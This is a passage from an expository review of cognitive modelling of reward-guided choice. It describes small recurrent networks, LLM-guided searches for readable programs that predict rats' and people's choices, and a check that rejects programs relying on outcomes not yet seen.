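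The two-unit network also showed that, after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action drifted towards the value of the other action instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, which then predicted nearly as well as the network. This is a stronger test than fit alone because it shows that people can extract the pattern from the network and use it in an ordinary formula.

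These networks are far from universal. Ji-An and colleagues note that the update equation of their units limits what a one-unit network can do, and that more complex behaviour may need another architecture. In simulations, however, the networks matched the predictions of the classical learners that had produced the data. They can represent the known theories and some similar strategies, including ones that theorists had missed. The number of units is only an estimate of how much an animal remembers, because accuracy sometimes fell as units were added, which suggests that there was too little data to fit a larger network.

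### Searching over short programs

A short computer program can also express a theory of choice in a form people can read. Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, used a language model to propose and revise programs that predict how rats choose between two actions with changing rewards. The programs predicted the rats' choices better than the best existing cognitive model, but a simple unrestricted network significantly outperformed both. As in the gamble experiment, the network showed that the readable theories still missed something. The language model also biases the search, since prompts that described the data and suggested reinforcement learning led to better programs than uninformative prompts did.

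Flexible networks do not always predict human choices best. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict how 411 people play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer opponent. The search rewarded both accurate predictions and simple code. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting programs predicted play better than their baseline models, which included a recurrent network. If a short program can predict better than a flexible network, the network's accuracy is not the upper limit, and a readable theory that matches a network may still leave room for improvement.

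A generated program can also predict well by using outcomes that the person had not yet seen when choosing. To detect this, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, alter the data after randomly selected trials and reject any program whose predictions for those trials change.
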